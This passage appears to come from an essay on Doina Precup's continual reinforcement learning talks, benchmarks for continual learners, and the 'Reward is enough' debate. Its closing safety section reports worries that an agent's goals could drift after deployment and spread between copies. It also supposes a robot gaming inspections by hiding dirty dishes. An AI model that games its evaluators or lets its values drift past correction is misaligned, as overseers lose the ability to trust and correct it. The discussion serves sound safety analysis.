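They first tested this in a 5-by-5 grid with a goal in each corner, and changed the goals' rewards every 50 episodes. They measured the agent's prediction errors on the current task and on the other tasks. Ordinary learning made large errors at the start of each task, and its predictions for the other tasks got worse as it adapted. Wiping the estimates at every change did badly because the agent lost everything it had learned. The split value function had low errors on both measures.

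The procedure requires the agent to know when a task ends, which a robot in a kitchen usually doesn't. The endless grid is a more convincing test because the changes came without warning, and the agent coped by shrinking its transient part at regular intervals. Both tests only covered predictions of reward. The same split should work for any GVF, because the learning rule is the same, but that still needs testing.

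Besides forgetting, deep networks that train for a long time can lose *plasticity*, the ability to learn new things. In an experiment from the 2026 lecture, a network had to distinguish more and more classes of images, and many of its units went dormant, meaning they were active less than 1% of the time. One remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps reinitialising a small fraction of the units. In the 2024 lecture, Precup objects that such methods, which mostly reset weights, preserve plasticity but reduce stability, the retention of what the network already knows.

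### How to tell what an agent knows

Precup closed the 2019 and 2020 talks with the question of how to evaluate an agent that never stops learning. According to Synced, she told the Montreal audience that returns are essential but too simplistic. For example, just before the charger moves, an ordinary learner and an agent with a split value function can both have the right values, so they behave alike and earn the same return. But only the second has kept a useful estimate for the other location, and this difference doesn't appear in the returns until the charger moves back.

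Precup finds it interesting to watch what an agent does, but hard to draw conclusions from it. She adds that open-sourcing the code and making results reproducible won't solve the problem by themselves, since a reproducible experiment can still measure the wrong thing.

Precup suggests learning from schools, which ask many different questions, and developing a "certification" system for AI agents. She thinks this may matter more than interpretability as researchers currently define it, which she compares to brain scans. She has a point, since a restaurant finds out whether someone can cook by giving them a trial shift. But an exam covers only what the examiner thought to ask, so I don't expect certification to replace looking inside the agent.

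More specifically, she proposes that experimenters state what the agent should know by now, or how it should behave if it knows it, and design an experiment to test this hypothesis. For example, a robot that has learned that wet potatoes make hot oil spit should dry them before frying, even in a kitchen it has never seen. Meanwhile, researchers should "let the agent continue training without tinkering with the task or the algorithm". If they adjust the learning rate after every disappointing run, the final result will partly reflect their own knowledge.

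The 5-by-5 grid comes close to such a test because it measures the agent's predictions for tasks it isn't doing. But Anand and Precup tuned every method's learning rate. This is fair to the competing methods, but an agent with only one life can't try several learning rates and keep the best.

#### Benchmarks in 2026

Two benchmarks from 2026 resemble Precup's proposals, though they test language-model agents. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, run each system twice on the same sequence of problems. It keeps its memory in one run and starts afresh for every problem in the other. They then calculate the normalised gain:

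$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}_{\text{memory}} - \bar{r}_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}_{\text{fresh}}}$

Suppose the maximum score is 100. A system that scores 80 both times has a gain of 0, while one that goes from 40 to 60 has a gain of 33%. The first has the higher total, but only the second has learned from experience. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) also argues against relying on total reward, which mixes up how much a system learns with how strong it was at the start.

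In one of the six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database and scores higher if it uses fewer queries. Halfway through, the tables get new names and formats, so part of what the agent has learned is out of date. The best system across all domains, which had a gain of 25.4%, kept its whole history in its context, the text the model can read as it works. Dedicated memory systems mostly did worse than this simple method, although one, Mem0, matched it when both used GPT-5.4 (20.2% and 20.1%).

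The agents' mistakes are also informative. One agent's sales forecast was too high. After feedback, it produced one that was too low, then returned to the first number as if the earlier feedback had been lost. Another agent disregarded relevant notes because it classified them as being about a different study.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is organized more like a school, with 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels, and an agent has to pass one level to unlock the next. In one task, an engineer's assistant compares two versions of a chip design, then diagnoses a bug, and later writes up the faults for customers. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.67% of levels when it could revise a failed submission once, and finished all five levels in 28 tasks.

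These scores don't isolate learning. Among the 17 systems, the median pass rate was 62.5% at the first level, and the median share of tasks finished was 8.33%. An agent that learned nothing and had a 62.5% chance of passing each level would finish about 9.5% of tasks. Later levels also have more requirements, so an agent could be learning even if its pass rate stays steady. According to the paper, measuring what an agent carries over from one task to another would require a separate comparison, with its memory reset before each task. *Continual Learning Bench* includes a comparison of this kind, so it is the better test of Precup's question.

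Newer models have since overtaken those used in both benchmarks, so the scores will become outdated sooner than the designs. More fundamentally, the models' weights stayed fixed, so the systems learned only by keeping notes, skills or a record of past events, whereas Precup's agents change their value functions as they go.

Testing becomes harder once the weights change too. In a 2025 keynote, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan argued that many methods for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single, fixed model. One of her examples is post-training with feedback, in which developers use RL to shape a model's behaviour before release. If the model keeps learning after that, it may forget this training, just as an ordinary learner forgets a charger's old location.

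A certificate would have the same problem, since it describes the agent only on the day of the exam. Examiners could repeat the exam, but a continual learner would change by learning from it. Copies may be a poor way for a small agent to learn, but examiners could test a new copy as often as they like and then delete it, leaving the original unchanged.

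## Whether reward is enough to produce knowledge

In 2019 Precup was telling audiences that return is too simple a measure of what an agent has learned. Two years later she co-wrote, with Silver, Singh and Sutton, a paper whose title seems to contradict this. *Reward is enough* (Silver et al., 2021) proposes that we can explain intelligence, and abilities such as perception and language, as means by which an agent maximises its reward.

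"Reward Is Enough" gives the example of a kitchen robot whose only reward is for cleanliness. The robot has to tell dirty utensils from clean ones, remember where things are, and predict mess from what people say in order to keep the kitchen clean, so these abilities don't need separate rewards.

The hypothesis would be trivial if designers could reward the robot for recognising utensils. Silver and colleagues claim that many simple rewards would lead to similar abilities, as long as the environment is complex enough. In their most extreme example, an agent gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn about tides, invent tools and persuade people to help.

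Silver and colleagues also conjecture that powerful agents that learn by trial and error in complex environments will, in practice, develop general intelligence. The hypothesis could be true even if this conjecture is false. For example, a squirrel's knowledge of nuts may exist because it helps the squirrel eat, even if no program could learn as much in a reasonable time. The paper offers no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need.

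### The argument about knowledge

Silver and colleagues define knowledge as information inside the agent, such as the parameters it uses to choose actions, predict reward or predict features of future observations. This definition covers both what Precup calls procedural knowledge and what she calls predictive knowledge.

Some knowledge has to be innate. A newborn gazelle must run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. But an early human might have been born in the Arctic and needed to know about polar bears and ice, or in Africa and needed to know about lions and mud. Nobody could be born knowing everything that might matter in every possible life. An agent without the capacity for all this knowledge has to learn what its own circumstances require. Precup's small-agent view also starts from this limit on capacity.

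The argument is easier to assess as three premises, though the paper doesn't set it out like this:

- A single reward can express the agent's goal.
- In a rich world, an agent can't collect much reward without knowledge.
- An agent could acquire that knowledge in practice through trial and error.

Precup's talks mostly support the claim that an agent could acquire the knowledge in practice. Silver and colleagues mention that learning might produce "predictions, models or skills", but leave open how it would do so, which they call the central question of RL research. Options, option models and general value functions are possible answers. The talks do little to defend the idea that one reward can express any goal. In the 2022 lecture, Precup simply states that maximising return allows one to formulate goals, and cites the 2021 paper.

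### One reward and many predictions

The talks seem to conflict with the paper because the agents they describe learn about many signals besides reward. According to RE•WORK, Precup also told the Montreal audience that a lifelong learner no longer has just one task.

The most likely explanation is that reward sets the goal, and the agent learns other predictions because they help it reach that goal. A cooking robot gets no reward for predicting when the oil will be hot, but the prediction lets it cut potatoes in the meantime. Precup comes close to saying this in the 2022 lecture, where the focus "remains on maximizing return" but "the agent can choose to learn about other signals". She adds that the division into tasks exists "only in the agent's head", where it helps the agent work out which choices led to a reward. Silver and colleagues likewise allow an agent to use additional signals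 if they help it collect reward later.

This is still an interpretation, since Precup doesn't discuss the apparent conflict in the lectures. The summary of her interview in TWIML's *Hierarchical and Continual RL with Doina Precup* (2022) credits her with the hypothesis that reward in a complex environment could lead an agent to develop attributes of intelligence, but it doesn't mention the role of other predictions.

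Even if this reading is right, the agent still has to decide which predictions to learn. Reward can show that a prediction is useful only after the agent has learned it and acted on it. The robot could learn to predict the oil's temperature or the flicker of the kitchen light, and at first it has no way to tell which will be useful. In the experiment with successor features, the researchers chose the predictions for the agent.

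### Whether one reward can express any goal

The *reward hypothesis* is the idea that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Silver and colleagues distinguish it from their own hypothesis, which is about the abilities that arise from pursuing any one goal.

Abel and colleagues, including Precup, tested a formal version of the reward hypothesis in "On the Expressivity of Markov Reward", which won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS 2021. A *Markov reward* depends only on the present step and not on what happened earlier. McGill University's *On Tasks and Rewards*, a slide deck about the paper, gives three ways to specify a task:

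- a set of acceptable policies, such as all those that reach the goal in under 10 steps on average
- a ranking of policies, such as "reach the goal in 5 steps, else within 10, else don't bother"
- a ranking of individual paths, such as preferring to reach the goal safely and avoiding lava at all costs

Each type includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is "Always go in the same direction". Suppose a robot is in a ring-shaped corridor and may go clockwise or anticlockwise, as long as it never turns back. The reward would have to make both directions optimal and every policy that mixes them worse. But each route passes through every square, so if both routes are optimal, both moves are optimal in every square. A robot that goes back and forth is therefore making an optimal move every time, and its return is just as high.

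Making one direction more valuable doesn't help. If going clockwise earns more, a robot going anticlockwise can increase its return by turning back at some square, so at least one forbidden policy has a higher return than an acceptable one.

The counterexample works because the robot's state doesn't include its last move. If designers add it, they can give the robot a reward of 1 for repeating that move and 0 for reversing it. *Reward is enough* avoids the counterexample in a similar way, because it lets everything the environment sends the agent, including reward, depend on the entire history. The result therefore shows a limit of the standard Markov framework more than it refutes the paper.

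Abel and colleagues also provide an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. It works because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weights reflect how often and how soon the policy collects each one. Requiring one policy to be worth more than another therefore gives a linear inequality, and computers can solve sets of these efficiently. The method assumes a finite environment and does not consider how the agent would learn.

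The argument about knowledge doesn't depend much on whether every goal can be expressed as a reward. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles needs to know about tides even if no reward can express some other task. The question matters more to people who want a machine to do something specific and do it safely.

#### Keeping rewards apart

In "Scalar Reward is Not Enough", a 2022 reply to Silver and colleagues, Vamplew and colleagues argue in part that safe systems need several rewards and should keep them separate.

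Suppose a cooking robot gets a reward of 1 for each dish and −20 for spilling hot oil. If it rushes, it can make one more dish, with a 1-in-30 chance of a spill. The expected gain from rushing is 1 − 20/30, or about 0.33, so it rushes. A larger penalty would make the robot more careful, but the designer has to guess the right size in advance. If the robot tracks dishes and spills separately, the designer can set a limit on spills and have it make as many dishes as possible within that limit.

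Silver and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives or an aversion to risk. Sutton defends the same view in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), a conversation with the psychologist Stephen Hanson. He says people manage to trade off goals they may think are separate, such as a fancy car and a nice place to live. To him, this suggests that these goals are strategies for reaching a single one.

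In practice the two positions can be quite close. A 2025 lecture, McGill University's *Safety and alignment. Continual (Never-Ending) Reinforcement Learning*, describes a method by Dai and colleagues that gives a language model's answers separate scores for helpfulness and harm. In simplified form, the method maximises average helpfulness R while keeping average harm C below a limit d:

$\max_{\theta} \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; R(\theta) - \lambda\,(C(\theta) - d)$

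Here θ stands for the model's parameters. The weight λ increases while harm is above the limit, which penalizes harm more heavily, and decreases when harm falls below it. At any moment the model learns from one combined number, but the method needs a separate measure of harm to adjust λ. So Vamplew and colleagues are right about what a system should measure, even if the model learns from a single number.

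Separate measures are also useful when priorities change, which Behdin and colleagues expect after deployment, for example when regulators update safety rules. Successor features would suit such changes because the agent could track dishes and spills separately. However, Precup presents them as a way to reuse knowledge, not as a safety measure.

### Whether collecting reward takes knowledge

The psychologist and AI researcher Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless". He also thinks it is circular. Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and measure success by reward, so the claim that maximising reward produces intelligence is hardly informative. Roitblat compares this to a Molière character's explanation that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

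In the conversation with Hanson, Sutton said that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". He came close to conceding Roitblat's point, though he wasn't answering Roitblat.

The charge of circularity is weaker against the claim about knowledge, because the paper defines knowledge without referring to reward. An agent could collect plenty of reward and know very little. For example, a robot rewarded for having a full battery could sit on its charger forever. Silver and colleagues could answer that a world where this works isn't rich enough. But if "rich" only means "requiring knowledge", the argument is circular again.

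To avoid this, researchers could train several agents in the same world, each with a different simple reward, and then test them on facts that aren't part of any of the rewards. It would be evidence for the hypothesis if the pebble collector and an agent that collects driftwood both learned to predict tides, and evidence against it if each learned only a few tricks for its own task. The experiment needs a rich enough world, however, and most environments in RL research are definitely not rich enough, according to McGill University's *Reward is Enough*, a 2025 lecture on the paper.

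Sutton's remarks about curiosity raise another difficulty. He told Hanson that people value understanding the world apart from immediate benefits such as food, and that this may be part of their reward. If designers reward an agent for understanding things, it is unsurprising that the agent gains knowledge. Silver and colleagues allow an agent to have an internal reward that serves its designers' goal, and evolution may have made animals curious because curiosity helped them survive. But then the agent's knowledge depends partly on the designers or the evolutionary process that produced its internal reward.

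Roitblat's better objection is that reward only selects among alternatives and can't create them. A mouse in a cave doesn't learn to fly and use sonar, however useful those abilities would be. He points out that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, started with the rules, a list of possible moves and a method for searching through them. Its designers had already turned each game into a problem that a computer could solve.

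Sutton agrees with part of this. When Hanson asked why the paper doesn't explain how agents build models, Sutton replied, "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." He thinks reward drives an agent to build a model because the agent needs one to get reward.

Precup's work answers Roitblat only in part, because reward can shape new skills but so far only with quite a lot of human help. Option-critic learns skills that nobody specified, but people still choose the actions, the network and the number of options, and the skills tend to get shorter when they are trained only to maximize return.

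### Whether agents could learn it in practice

Language models are harder to reconcile with the conjecture about trial and error, because they get much of their knowledge by predicting text that people wrote, and developers apply RL only afterwards. The hypothesis could still be true, since reward could be enough to produce knowledge without being the only way to do so. But the way language models are trained suggests that trial and error isn't the easiest way to acquire broad knowledge.

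Silver and colleagues, who knew about the early successes of language models, argued that predicting text might not be enough for language with a purpose, such as persuading someone or negotiating for food. They also expected learning from a fixed dataset to work only for problems that the data already largely solves. For example, a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. Developers now combine text prediction with reinforcement learning, so the disagreement is mostly about how much each contributes.

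Text prediction can be counted as reward maximisation. The 2025 safety lecture from McGill University treats ordinary prediction as a special case of sequential decision-making, in which the predicted label is the action and the loss serves as the reward. Next-word prediction fits this description. But counting it this way preserves the hypothesis by making it trivial, because designers chose this reward specifically to teach prediction.

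A more promising option is to treat what a model learns from text as its innate knowledge, like the gazelle's fear of lions. Silver and colleagues accept that designers can give an agent knowledge in advance, but they expect more of it to come from the agent's own experience as environments become richer and lives longer. So far, developers have given language models most of their knowledge before release.

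Sutton expects this to change. In a 2025 book chapter, "Welcome to the Era of Experience", he and Silver predict that new agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning "predominantly from experience". In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*, the host summarizes Sutton's argument that language models can't learn on the job, so they will need a new architecture however large they get. Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually. According to the summary of Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

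These are Sutton's views, and Precup may not share them. By 2024 she was calling it "more debatable" that an agent should rely on its own experience alone. The 2025 lecture on the paper is also cautious, describing it as a thought experiment and suggesting that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might be a better title. The slides are unsigned, and Precup shared that year's lectures with Isabeau Prémont-Schwarz, according to McGill University's *Reinforcement learning (COMP-579)* (2025), so the suggested title may not be Precup's.

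Some evidence comes from products that keep learning from reward after release. Behdin and colleagues describe Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers collect feedback and update the model every 1.5 to 2 hours. With this method, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. The model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion, which is useful but adds little to the knowledge needed to write code at all. The reward also covers only a single step, so the example doesn't show that an agent can learn long-term skills.

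Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders is closer to what Precup has in mind. Since 2021 it has updated its value estimates from live results, and sending a driver somewhere changes which matches are possible later. Behdin and colleagues report that it added more than $30 million a year in revenue. The system shows that an agent can learn valuable predictions from a stream of real experience, though only about one narrow problem that engineers defined.

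### What the talks say about safety

Precup says very little about safety in her talks on building knowledge. The subject doesn't come up in the slides of the 2022 and 2023 lectures, or in the abstracts of the 2023 workshop talk and the 2026 talk.

The closest source on this question is an unsigned McGill University lecture on safety from 2025. It criticises the common view that developers need to align an AI with their values only once. It describes alignment as an "infinite game", which people play in order to keep playing, and recommends endless adaptation. It also includes slides by Dan Wood on what alignment could mean, from following a user's intentions to doing what is morally right.

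Continual adaptation has its own risks. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post about language-model agents, warns that a model's goals and values could change after deployment and spread between copies through shared memory. Safety training would also no longer be the last thing to shape the model. Treating alignment as an infinite game therefore helps only if developers can still correct the agent.

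The choice of reward is also a safety problem. Steven Byrnes, in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with Silver and Sutton that agents will learn mainly from experience, but strongly disagrees that the two researchers know, even in outline, how to make such agents care about human welfare.

*Reward is enough* gives some reason to share this worry. Its pebble collector closely resembles Nick Bostrom's AI that converts the Earth into paperclips, the example that opens Wood's slides. Silver and colleagues use the pebbles to show that even an innocuous reward can require great intelligence. Likewise, an innocuous reward does not limit what an agent might do to get more of it. In a footnote, they suggest that people might judge the kitchen robot's work through occasional inspections. Even that robot could go wrong, because if it knew enough about kitchens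 and people, it could get a perfect score by hiding the dirty dishes just before the inspector arrived.
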